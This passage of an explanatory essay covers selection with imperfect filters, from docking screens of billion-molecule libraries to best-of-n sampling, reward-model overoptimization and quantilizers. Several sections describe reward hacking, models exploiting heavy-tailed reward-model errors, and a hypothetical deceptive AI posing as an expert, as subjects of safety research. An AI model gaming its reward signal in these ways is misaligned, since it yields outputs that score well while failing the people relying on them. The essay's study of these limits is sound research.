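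The second assay helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If a fifth of the first assay's false hits are coloured compounds that interfere with its optical reading, a second assay that uses the same kind of reading will pass those 2,000 compounds again, and only about 4 percent of the list will be real. Chemists therefore add a counter-screen, a test designed to catch compounds that produce a signal for the wrong reason.

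In Scannell and Bosley's model, a second test helps most when it correlates strongly with the final outcome and weakly with the first test. It can make the hit list worse if it correlates strongly with the first test and only weakly with the outcome. This could happen with two binding tests that both tend to pass greasy molecules, because a compound that passes both is more likely to be greasy. Agreement between tests is therefore poor evidence that either is valid.

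Several mediocre tests may also do worse than one good one. When Scannell and Bosley set every threshold at the top tenth of candidates, a single test that had a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome required 14 candidates for each real success. Two tests in series at 0.7 required 33, and three at 0.6 required 70. The tests correlated with one another as strongly as with the outcome, so they shared many of their errors.

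Combining tests can work very well when their errors are independent. If two such tests each have a correlation of 0.5 with the true value, the average of their scores has a correlation of 0.63. Applying both to 10,000 candidates yields a gain of 2.44 standard deviations, about the same as applying one of them to a million candidates, but takes only 20,000 tests instead of a million.

A weak filter can be useful if a strong one follows it. A cheap test with a correlation of 0.5 could reduce a million candidates to the best-scoring thousand, and a perfect but expensive test could then choose among those. The expected gain is about 4.5 standard deviations, compared with 2.43 for the cheap test alone and 3.24 for the expensive test applied to a thousand unscreened candidates. Perfect testing of the whole million would give 4.86. The cheap test only has to keep enough of the best candidates,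 but the final choice still depends on the accuracy of the last test.

### Libraries of billions

Virtual screening uses a computer program as the cheap first filter. Docking programs fit a model of each molecule into a protein's binding site and estimate how well it binds. The molecules need not exist yet, because chemical suppliers list compounds they can make on demand. *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) reports that the number of readily accessible molecules had grown from 3.5 million to over 29 billion since 2016.

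To test the effect of library size, they docked between 344 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three receptors, then drew random subsets of 100,000 or more molecules. The scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in size, with no sign of a limit. This is the pattern expected if the scores have an exponential tail.

The very highest scores rose faster than that because they belonged to artefacts, molecules that scored well through errors in the scoring program. In the largest library docked against the sigma-2 receptor, the program had the wrong arrangement of hydrogen atoms for over 98 percent of the top 100 molecules. Beyond the top 100,000, such artefacts almost disappeared.

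An example from Lyu and colleagues shows why a larger library makes this worse. If one molecule in 100,000 gets a spuriously excellent score, a library of a million contains 10 of them and a library of a billion contains 10,000. A chemist who tests the top 100 wastes 10 tests in the first case and all 100 in the second. The selection formula misses this problem because it is based on the same straight-line relation between score and value at every score. These artefacts break that relation at the top, so a correlation measured on ordinary compounds is a poor guide to the top few in a billion. They are also hard to remove in advance, because they are too rare to show up in small trial runs and their causes differ from one receptor to another.

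Lyu and colleagues suggest choosing molecules from a range of high ranks. In their simulations, they took 20 molecules from each of five rank bands, reaching down to the millionth place. In the larger libraries, this reduced the share of artefacts among the 100 chosen molecules from 100 percent to between 25 and 50 percent. Like a quantilizer, the method gives up some of the highest scores to avoid depending on them, and the loss in score is small if the top million molecules in a billion have nearly equal scores.

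Despite the artefacts, larger libraries have produced more and better hits in the laboratory. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (Liu, Mailhot and colleagues, 2025) compares a screen that docked 1.7 billion molecules against AmpC and tested 1,521 of them with an earlier one that docked 99 million and tested 44. The hit rate was 11.4 percent in the smaller screen and 22.4 percent in the larger one, according to medchemash's *Virtual screening. Validated*.

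That difference is less certain than it looks, because 11.4 percent of 44 is only five hits. A screen with a true hit rate of 22.4 percent would produce five or fewer hits in 44 tests about 5 percent of the time. When the researchers sampled smaller sets from their own 1,521 molecules, the hit rate stabilized only after several hundred tests. A more persuasive comparison uses equal numbers of molecules. According to medchemash, taking 44 molecules from the larger screen gives a hit rate of 47.7 percent. That screen's overall rate was lower because the team also tested molecules much further down the ranking.

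Mailhot and colleagues then extended the library to 13.2 billion molecules. They compared 187 tested molecules from it with the 187 top-scoring tested molecules from the 1.7-billion screen, and found 27 reasonably strong inhibitors in the larger library's set and 11 in the smaller's. They caution that AmpC is an enzyme they know unusually well. For another target, *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* similarly reports more potent compounds from a library of 2.6 billion than from one of 7 million, but only 34 molecules from the smaller library were tested in the laboratory, too few for a firm comparison of hit rates.

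The AmpC screens used other filters besides docking. AmpC binds almost exclusively to negatively charged molecules, so the chemists considered only those, and they inspected candidates by eye before ordering them. Over 96 percent of the 727 molecules in the top-scoring group of the 1.7-billion screen were negatively charged, and most of the rest had scored well only because of errors in the docking program, so the charge rule also removed artefacts. The rising hit rates therefore support using large libraries with several filters, but they don't show that docking alone would have done as well.

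A second scoring method can serve the same purpose where no such rule is available. Practical Fragments (2024), a drug-discovery blog, explains that an artefact may be specific to the scoring method that produced it. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) describes a test of this idea on the enzyme AmpC. The researchers rescored high-ranking molecules with different physical calculations, flagged 39 as likely artefacts, and had them made and tested along with 89 that looked plausible. None of the 39 inhibited AmpC. At the 22.4 percent hit rate of the larger AmpC screen, about nine of them would have worked on average, and the chance of none working would have been about one in 20,000.

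Docking is still a rough filter even among molecules that pass such checks. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* includes an analysis of 1,293 high-ranking molecules tested on AmpC, of which 247 were real inhibitors. Docking ranked a randomly chosen inhibitor above a randomly chosen inactive molecule 76.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The figures for Boltz-2 and AlphaFold 3, two neural networks that predict how molecules bind, were 68.1 and 60.5 percent. Among the inhibitors, all three methods tracked potency only weakly, and that weakness matters when most of the reward goes to the single best compound. Mailhot and colleagues note that the 1.7-billion-molecule screen found an inhibitor about twice as potent as the best in its top-scoring 187, but that this inhibitor ranked 391st by docking score among the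 molecules tested.

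## When selecting harder makes the result worse

The selection formula predicts that more candidates always help, but it relies on a linear relation between score and true value that broke down among the top scorers in the docking screens. Researchers can study this breakdown more closely in language models because they can generate thousands of answers to one question and grade every one.

Best-of-n sampling with a reward model as the filter does not change the answers, only how likely each one is to be the result. Let u be the share of the model's possible answers that a given answer outscores, so that the worst has rank 0 and the best has rank 1. A single draw is equally likely to land at any rank, but the winner of n draws has the probability density

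n × u^(n − 1),

which piles up near 1 as n grows. At n = 64, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1 percent of scores, as Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, point out. How well the filter ranks the other 99 percent then has little effect on the result.

Researchers often express this optimization pressure as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each selected answer, they take the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made it, and then average over the selected answers. For best-of-n the divergence is

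ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 0.19 for two draws, 5.9 for a thousand and 12.8 for a million.

### The measured rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements of so many answers would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then selected answers with a proxy and scored the selected answers with the gold model. As n, the number of candidate answers, grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

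They fitted the gain in gold score from best-of-n with the formula

gain = d × (α − β × d),

where d is the square root of the divergence and α and β are constants for each proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would come at about 147 draws, but using up the whole gain would take 24 million, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Larger proxies, and proxies with more training data, reached higher peaks. The formula is a fit to data and does not explain why the score falls. The gold model was also only another neural network, so the experiment measured how one model departs from another.

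Later work on tasks with checkable answers found steeper falls. Yu and colleagues, who found the loss on school mathematics described earlier, also tested the same reward model on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Accuracy peaked at 17.3 percent and fell to 1.7 percent at 512 draws.

Selecting harder does not always make the result worse. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score was at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in MBPP+, a set of short Python exercises. One of those six reward models was most accurate at two draws and lost 5.9 percentage points by 32, and three others reduced accuracy from the second draw onwards. But 32 draws is a small search, and accuracy that is still rising at that point may fall with more draws.

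### How many times the curve can turn

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four courses that average true value can take as selection gets stronger:

- It rises throughout.
- It rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking and which is overoptimization in the sense used here.
- It falls and then rises.
- It falls throughout.

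In their account, the shape of the curve depends on how true value changes with the score at the two ends of the ranking. For example, if true value rises with the score among the worst answers and falls with it among the best, the curve rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. They call the strength of selection at which true value starts to fall the hacking threshold.

Suppose the average true value at rank u is u − u^99. It follows the rank closely over most of the range, peaks at the 95th percentile, and drops to zero at the very top. The average true value of the best of n is then

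n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 99).

The average true value is 0.49 for one draw, rises to 0.82 at ten draws, and falls back to 0.49 at 99. With a perfect filter, the buyer with the convex payoff in the earlier example would have paid for about 7,850 draws. With this filter, the average true value at 1,000 draws is only 0.09, even if the draws are free.

The theorem behind the four courses mainly requires that true value be bounded and that stronger selection shift probability steadily towards higher scores. Best-of-n meets the second condition, because increasing the number of draws multiplies the probability of each rank by a factor that rises with the rank. Khalaf and colleagues conclude that the curve can turn at most once.

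That conclusion is too broad, because accuracy can fall and then recover as the number of draws grows. Suppose answers are correct only if the filter ranks them between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1 percent. Both conditions hold, but the accuracy of best-of-n rises from 40 percent at one draw to 61 percent at three, falls to 5 percent at 50, and recovers to 63 percent at 1,000. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker result that allows for this case. They show that the best-of-n curve changes direction no more often than the calibration curve, which plots average true value against proxy rank. If true value rises with rank up to some point and falls after it, best-of-n has a single peak, and a user who stops when the next draw no longer helps has found it. A user who doesn't know the shape of the calibration curve can't be sure that the first decline is permanent.

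### The contest between two tails

When each answer is either correct or incorrect, best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) therefore compares the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers. Going from one draw to two raises accuracy if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. At very large n, accuracy depends on which distribution extends to higher scores.

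If both distributions are normal, the averages decide how the curve starts and the spreads decide how it ends.

| Average score of correct answers | Spread of their scores | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than for incorrect answers | Wider | Rises throughout |
| Higher | Narrower | Rises, then falls towards 0 |
| Lower | Wider | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Lower | Narrower | Falls throughout |

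The second row describes a filter that scores correct answers higher on average but can still fail at large n, because the scores of incorrect answers vary more and so include the highest ones. Yano and colleagues used several leading reward models to score the 10,000 answers per problem from Brown and colleagues' experiment. Correct answers had the higher average score, but incorrect ones often had the wider spread.

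To estimate where the curve turns, they apply the √(2 ln n) approximation for the best of n normal draws to both distributions. The two maxima are then equal at

n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

Suppose the scores of correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of incorrect answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3. The means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, so n* is exp(1/0.18), or about 260. Halving the difference in standard deviations would raise n* to about 4.5 billion, so a small error in estimating the standard deviations changes n* greatly.

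Yano and colleagues say that n* marks a crossover and not the exact optimum, and in this example the two are far apart. If half of all answers are correct, direct calculation shows that accuracy peaks at 71 percent with about 15 draws. It is 64 percent at 260 draws and doesn't fall back to 50 percent, the accuracy of a single draw, until about 3,700. The peak comes early because accuracy starts to fall well before the two maxima are equal. They become equal later than the formula predicts because √(2 ln n) overstates the maximum. Yano and colleagues found that n* agreed well with the best n in their own simulations, but this example suggests using it only as a rough guide.

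The filter in the example ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 73 percent of the time, but the decline can't be predicted from this figure. Developers usually judge reward models by such averages. Gui and colleagues show that changing the calibration curve only in the top fraction δ of ranks changes the result of best-of-n by at most n × δ times the range of true values. A fault in only the top 0.1 percent can therefore lower the result by at most 1 percent of the range at ten draws, but it can largely determine the result at several thousand.

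The way answers are presented to a reward model can also change how many draws give the highest accuracy. One model scored the same 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems in two formats. When the input included the question with each answer, accuracy peaked at 64 draws, and the later dip was too small to distinguish from chance. When the input was the answer alone, accuracy peaked at four draws and was 6 points lower by 256. Replacing the question with a blank while keeping the conversational format did not produce the same failure, so the change of format may have mattered more than the missing question.

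### Errors with heavy tails

How much a very high score reveals about a candidate depends on how rare large errors are.

Suppose a candidate's true value is equally likely to be 1 (good) or 0 (bad), and its score is the true value plus an independent error. A score of 10 then requires an error of 9 if the candidate is good and 10 if it is bad. The table gives the probability that a candidate is good, given its score, when errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, when their density falls as e^(−x), and when it falls as 1/x³.

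| Score | Normal error | Exponential tail | Heavy tail (1/x³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 70% |
| 10 | More than 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

With normal errors, an extra unit of error is so improbable at high scores that only a good candidate could plausibly score that high. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so a high score is almost no evidence that the candidate is good. Gui and colleagues prove the general result for a bounded true value and an independent error. As n grows, the true value of the best-of-n pick approaches the highest possible value under normal errors, levels off under exponential errors, and returns to the average of a random draw under heavy-tailed errors.

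True value can be slow to decline. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with up to 512 draws, the four heaviest-tailed error distributions produced a decline at every strength of correlation tested, but under the mildest, true value was still improving at 512. Normal errors are harmless only if their size doesn't depend on true value. When the filter made its largest errors on bad candidates, true value declined in several simulations, and in the worst case it fell below the result of choosing at random. One filter that produced a decline still ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly.

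These results assume that true value is bounded, which suits answers that are right or wrong but may not suit fields with convex payoffs. If true value has a heavier tail than the error, a very high score is good evidence of a very valuable candidate, so a user has to compare the two tails. Yano and colleagues make the same point about pass-or-fail problems, where heavy-tailed scores do no harm if the heavy tail comes from the correct answers.

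Developers who train a language model against a reward model often limit its average divergence from the original model, hoping to leave it little room to exploit the reward model's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this fails when those errors are heavy-tailed, because some models can then get an arbitrarily high score from the reward model with a tiny divergence and no gain in true value.

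For example, suppose the errors follow a Pareto distribution with a = 2 and a minimum of 1, so they average 2. A new model behaves like the original 99 percent of the time. The other 1 percent of the time, it draws from the billionth of the original's answers with the largest errors, which average about 63,000. The average error rises from 2 to about 634. The divergence is only 0.15, less than that of best-of-2, because divergence is an average in which a drastic change to 1 percent of cases counts for little. With normal errors, the same change would raise the average error by only 0.06 standard deviations.

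Best-of-n cannot do this, because it makes an answer at most n times as likely as before, while the new model makes those extreme answers ten million times as likely. But as n rises, that limit rises too, and the extreme errors have more influence. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, so filtering with those models may not pose the danger their theorem describes.

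### Tests that wrong answers can pass

Programmers often replace the reward model with a set of tests and keep sampling until a program passes. Scores then have no upper tail, but some incorrect programs pass. If a correct program always passes, an incorrect one passes with probability f, and a single attempt is correct with probability p, then the chance that the first program to pass is correct is

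p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

This formula does not depend on the number of attempts. If p is 10 percent and f is 5 percent, the accepted program is correct 69 percent of the time. A stronger model that is right 75 percent of the time on its first attempt does better without any tests.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *Inference Scaling fLaws*, tested this limit on two sets of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They reran programs that had passed the standard tests against more thorough ones. Weaker models had more false positives among their passing programs, so resampling a weak model could not raise it to the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong one. The false positives also tended to be worse in other ways, such as following coding conventions less closely.

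When a wrong program is worse than no program, extra attempts can also do harm. Suppose half of a set of problems are easy, with p = 0.5, and half are hard, with p = 0.001. Incorrect programs pass 2 percent of the time. A correct program earns 1, an incorrect one loses 1, and giving up earns nothing. The best limit is then five attempts, which earns an average of 0.42 per problem, compared with 0.08 for a limit of 100. Five attempts are nearly always enough for the easy problems, so the later ones go mostly to hard problems, where 95 percent of the programs that pass are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues also found that the best number of attempts could be below ten under realistic assumptions.

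Improving the tests would help more than improving the rule for when to stop. If f fell from 2 percent to 0.01 percent, 91 percent of accepted programs for the hard problems would be correct, and it would again be worth generating more attempts.

### What each remedy needs to know

Several remedies limit overoptimization in one round of best-of-n. Each targets a different fault in the filter, and using any of them requires some knowledge of where the errors are.

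| Remedy | Fault it targets | What the user must know |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Incorrect answers have the wider spread of scores | That scores form two bell curves, the higher one belonging to correct answers |
| Best-of-Poisson with tuned strength | True value falls beyond some proxy rank | The true value of a sample of scored answers |
| Pessimistic scoring | The filter errs most on unusual answers | What typical answers look like |
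| Tail calibration | Top scorers are worse than the average answer | True outcomes for several answers to each of many prompts |

To decide when to stop early, Yano and colleagues fit two bell curves to the scores as the answers arrive. If the lower curve is wider, they estimate n* and stop after that many answers, but never before 32. With a reward model especially prone to overoptimization, this raised accuracy and reduced computation on problems where the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n fell with more draws. On problems where more draws helped, it did not improve accuracy.

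The method needs no marked answers, but it assumes that the higher curve belongs to the correct ones. In their data, incorrect answers had the higher average score on 11 percent of problems. If correct answers also have the wider spread on such a problem, accuracy falls and then recovers, and the rule may stop the search before the recovery. The rule's minimum of 32 draws is also past the peak in the example where n* is 260.

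In Best-of-Poisson, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, the user draws one answer plus a random number of additional answers, with that number taken from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. With μ = 9, the average is ten draws, and 94 percent of searches use between 5 and 15. The only setting, μ, can take any positive value, so the user can adjust the selection pressure smoothly. For a given average proxy score, the method's divergence is within 0.007 of the smallest possible.

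True value under Best-of-Poisson also rises and then falls as μ increases, so randomizing the number of draws doesn't prevent the decline unless μ is chosen well. Khalaf and colleagues choose it with HedgeTune, an algorithm that uses answers with both proxy and true scores to calculate where the average true value stops rising. HedgeTune can also tune a softer form of best-of-n, which picks randomly among the n answers but favours high scorers. In one test, the researchers reversed the relation between proxy and true scores in the top 5 percent of answers. From about 50 draws onwards, the tuned soft version achieved roughly 10 percent more true value than ordinary best-of-n. When a proxy was wrong at every rank, the best setting was not to select at all.

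Pessimistic scoring lowers the score of any answer on which the filter may be unreliable. Yu and colleagues train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal signals. They then subtract the network's prediction error, which is larger for unusual answers, from the score. With 512 draws, this raised accuracy on the school mathematics problems from 71.5 to 81.1 percent.

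On BigBench-Hard, however, the corrected score reached only 11.0 percent at 512 draws, while selecting for typicality alone reached 22.1 percent. The reward model was making the choice worse on those tasks, and the correction only reduced its influence. Part of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model gave a higher score to a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format, and the penalty moved a correctly formatted answer to the top. The penalty works well when good answers look ordinary. In a field with convex payoffs, the best candidate may be valuable because it is unlike the others, and the penalty would lower its score for that difference.

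Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply pessimism to the selection rule instead of to each score. Their algorithm limits how far the distribution of chosen answers can move from the generator's, and they prove that extra draws do not push it into overoptimization. Yu and colleagues consider it too cautious because it treats good unusual answers the same as bad ones. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, also fix the strength of selection in advance. Their method repeatedly rewrites the end of an answer and accepts or rejects the change according to its effect on the score. More computation brings the results closer to a fixed target distribution, whereas in best-of-n it makes selection stronger. The user still has to decide how much to trust the reward model when setting the target.

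Tail calibration checks the top scorers directly. Gui and colleagues divided each task in two. On one half, they compared the accuracy of the four highest scorers out of 32 with the accuracy of all 32, and where the top four were worse, they chose a smaller n. They then tested that choice on the other half. In the six combinations with bad tails, accuracy was 9.2 points higher than with best-of-32, but the average gain over all 65 combinations was 0.85 points. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, predicted the failures almost as well in this data, but it doesn't show how many draws are safe. A check on 32 answers per prompt also cannot show that a search of a thousand is safe.

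Huang and colleagues prove that no selection rule can fully make up for an inaccurate filter. Let ε be the filter's root-mean-square error on the generator's ordinary output, and suppose the user wants to match an answer that the generator produces once in C draws. For any rule, there are cases in which the result falls short of that answer by at least

¼ × √C × ε.

With true values between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.01, the worst-case shortfall is 0.025 when the good answer appears once in 100 draws and 0.25 when it appears once in 10,000. A filter whose errors are small on the best answers can do much better. But this worst-case shortfall is largest for the rarest answers, which are often the ones worth searching for when the payoff is convex.

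## What one round of selection can and cannot do

The remedies in the previous section all require some knowledge of where a filter goes wrong. But with any filter, even one a saboteur designed, best-of-n sampling cannot make an output more than n times as likely as it is in a single draw from the generator. This limit is the main technical reason for thinking one filtered batch is safer than a maximizing agent.

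### The n-fold limit

Suppose the generator produces an output y with probability p(y). The proof takes two lines:

1. Best-of-n can return y only if at least one of the n draws is y.
2. Each draw is y with probability p(y), so the chance that at least one is y is at most n × p(y).

The same argument covers any group of outputs, such as all the disastrous ones. If one output in a billion is disastrous, best-of-10,000 selects a disaster with a probability of at most 10,000 in a billion, or 1 in 100,000. Reaching that rate would require a filter that ranked disasters above nearly everything else.

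Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability when no two outputs have the same score. It is

F(y)^n − G(y)^n,

where F(y) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and G(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. Suppose an output has a generator probability of one in a thousand. If it has the highest score of all, best-of-100 returns it 9.5 percent of the time, just under the limit of 10 percent. If its score is in the middle of the range, best-of-100 practically never returns it.

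No such limit applies to a maximizer that searches all possible outputs. If a disastrous output has the highest score, the maximizer picks it every time, however rarely the generator would have produced it. An abstract by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system built to win money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A model that imitates human traders would rarely propose a plan that crashes the market, and best-of-n with a modest n keeps such plans fairly rare.

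### How far the average output moves

The n-fold limit is the worst case for a single output. The divergence given in the previous section, ln n − (n − 1)/n, is an average over the selected outputs. The best of n draws is n × u^(n − 1) times as likely as a single draw to land at rank u, and the logarithm of this ratio is ln n + (n − 1) × ln u. For the best of n draws, ln u averages −1/n, which gives the formula. The earlier figure of 5.9 for a thousand draws is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms.

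*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the formula is exact when there are infinitely many outputs, each with its own score, and the scores vary continuously. In most other cases it is an upper bound, although many earlier papers had treated it as exact. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a generator with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. However many draws the user makes, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

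The same limit of 0.69 applies when half of the model's programs pass a user's tests and the user returns a random one that passes. For long texts scored on a fine scale, the formula is nearly exact. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With a thousand draws and a δ of one in a billion, this bound is 0.002.

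The best of a thousand draws has a 99.9 percent chance of coming from the top 0.7 percent of ranks, so a divergence of 5.9 is a larger change than it may sound. Someone who has read a hundred ordinary outputs and found nothing wrong may not have seen any like the one that selection will return.

Mroueh also shows that if the scores of ordinary outputs have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, any method with divergence D can raise the average score by at most √(2D) standard deviations. Best-of-1,000 has a divergence of 5.9, so the most it could gain is 3.44 standard deviations, and it gains 3.24. A model trained by reinforcement learning could do only slightly better with the same divergence, but it might be much less safe. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, the model made some extreme answers ten million times as likely with a divergence of only 0.15.

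### Quantilizers

Taylor's quantilizer, which she presented at a workshop in 2016, takes the limit on individual outputs as its starting point. It needs a trusted distribution, a score and a fraction q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, defines it by how it changes probabilities. Outputs above a threshold become 1/q times as likely as under the trusted distribution, and outputs below it have no chance at all. Outputs exactly at the threshold share whatever probability is left. One way to build it is as follows:

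1. Draw a large sample from the trusted distribution and estimate the score that only a fraction q of outputs exceed.
2. Draw again until an output exceeds that score.
3. Return that output.

Step 2 takes 1/q draws on average.

Now suppose each output y has a cost c(y) that the score leaves out. The cost is never negative, but nobody knows what it is. Let Q(y) be the probability that the quantilizer returns y. Since Q(y) is at most p(y)/q,

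expected cost = Σ Q(y) × c(y) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(y) × c(y).

The last sum is the expected cost of the trusted distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore has at most ten times that cost, and one with q = 0.01 at most a hundred times. The proof uses only the limit on each output's probability, so it also applies to best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q.

Taylor proved that the quantilizer achieves the highest average score of any rule that keeps the expected cost within 1/q times the original for every possible cost function. A rule that made some output more than 1/q times as likely as it originally was would break this guarantee if all the cost lay in that output. Every rule that meets the guarantee must therefore keep each output's probability within 1/q times the original. The quantilizer does this and maximizes the average score by giving the top-scoring outputs as much probability as the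 limit allows until no probability is left.

MIRI presents the quantilizer as a form of satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough. A common objection to satisficing agents is that one might meet its target by building a maximizer. A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to do this as the people or models behind its trusted distribution, so the risk is small if they almost never do it.

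The user still has to choose q. Let k be the average hidden cost of the trusted distribution, meaning the average amount by which the proxy score overstates the true value. If the hidden cost is never negative, the expected true value of a quantilizer is at least

average proxy score of the top fraction q − k/q.

Suppose k is 0.01 and proxy scores are exponential with mean 1. The top fraction q then averages 1 + ln(1/q), and the guaranteed minimum is highest at q = 1/100, where it is about 4.6 and the hidden cost could be as high as 1. With the convex payoff from the earlier examples, e^(X/2), the top fraction averages 2/√q. The guaranteed minimum is now highest at q = 1/10,000, where it is 100, but the hidden cost could also be as high as 100. A convex payoff thus gives even a careful user a reason to keep a fraction a hundred times smaller and accept a worst-case hidden cost a hundred times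 larger.

### How best-of-n compares

Best-of-n is close to a quantilizer with q = 1/n, as the figures for a thousand draws show.

| | Best of 1,000 | Quantilizer, q = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on any output's increase in probability | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |
| Divergence | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Chance of a result from outside the top 1/1,000 | 37% | 0% |
| Average score, normal | 3.24 | 3.37 |
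| Average score, exponential | 7.49 | 7.91 |
| Average score, Pareto (a = 2) | 56.1 | 63.2 |

The quantilizer has the higher average score in every row, which follows from its optimality. It makes everything in the top thousandth 1,000 times as likely, while best-of-n approaches that factor only for the very highest scorers and sometimes returns something from below the top thousandth.

A quantilizer is more cautious than best-of-n when both use the same number of draws. Suppose a user draws a million outputs and picks one at random from the best hundred. A draw that reaches the top hundred has a one in a hundred chance of being picked, so no output becomes more than 10,000 times as likely as it was in a single draw. Taking the single best could make an output up to a million times as likely. Picking from the best hundred also doesn't require an estimate of the threshold score.

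The *Quantilization* entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion took place, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design. Picking at random from the best hundred is easy to implement, but finding a trustworthy distribution is much harder.

### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee limits risk only to n times the generator's own, so it offers little if the generator's risk is high. Suppose one in a thousand of a model's programs contains a security hole that the filter happens to reward. Best-of-1,000 could then return such a program 63 percent of the time. The n-fold limit here is 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1, which rules out nothing.

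It is also hard to establish that a generator is safe enough. If a million sampled outputs contain no disaster, we can be 95 percent confident only that disasters are rarer than about three in a million. At that rate, best-of-10,000 could still select a disaster in about 3 percent of uses. Confirming a rate below one in a billion would take about three billion samples with no disasters, and a reliable way to check each one.

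*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about building quantilizers from language models, describes how a generator trained on human writing could be unsafe. If a user asks the model to write as a good person carrying out some task, it could instead imitate someone who merely believes he is good. Asking for an unusually capable person adds to the danger, and selecting hard among the answers might pick out something stranger, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. One commenter considers an unsafe training distribution a more serious problem than the statistical trade-off between safety and selection.

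The risk also adds up over many uses. If each use of best-of-10,000 has one chance in 100,000 of selecting a disaster, a service that runs it a million times a day could select ten disasters a day. Without selection, the same generator would produce about one every thousand days. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. When each choice builds on the one before, the factors by which selection raises the risk can multiply.

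The theorem doesn't cover harms that come from many outputs together, because it assigns each output a fixed amount of harm regardless of the others. Suppose a model advises selling a certain stock in one answer out of a thousand. If the filter favours this advice, best-of-1,000 could give it to 63 percent of users. One sale does no harm, but thousands on the same morning could crash the price. The theorem also assumes that rejected candidates have no effect. If each attempt acts on the world before the filter sees it, as an agent with internet access might, a thousand attempts do on average a thousand times the harm of one, whichever one the filter picks.

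The guarantee can also fail when some outputs have hidden benefits, because these offset hidden harms in the average. Suppose half of a generator's outputs do 10 units of unmeasured harm and the other half do 10 units of unmeasured good. The average net harm is zero, so the bound of twice the average is also zero, but a quantilizer with q = 1/2 might select only the harmful half and do 10 units of harm. Carey's version of the theorem assumes a limit on hidden benefits and weakens the guarantee accordingly. If neither hidden benefits nor hidden losses are bounded, only exact imitation of the trusted distribution has a guarantee. If losses are bounded but benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximizing, depending on the numbers.

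A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says that the hidden cost of each action must be bounded above. That is stricter than the theorem requires, because an output can be arbitrarily bad if it is rare enough to keep the average cost low. The post's author replies that useful bounds on the cost may not exist. This doubt also applies to the average, since k can't be computed without a description of the cost.

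Carey tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks with deliberately poor proxy scores. In the Hopper task, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. Carey trained networks to imitate only the top fraction of human demonstrations, ranked by the proxy, and compared them with agents trained to maximize the proxy. On all three tasks, the maximizers scored high on the proxy and low on true performance, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, the quantilizer that used the top 1 percent did substantially better in Hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks.

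The theorem's guarantee applied to only one of those two, a pinball game in which players could run up the score by trapping the ball. Carey points out that a network learns from a sample of demonstrations and only approximates the quantilizer, so its performance can fall below the guarantee. These results suggest that quantilizing is safer than maximizing a bad proxy, but they are weaker evidence that it is better than using the generator alone.

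### Whether the added power is worth the cost

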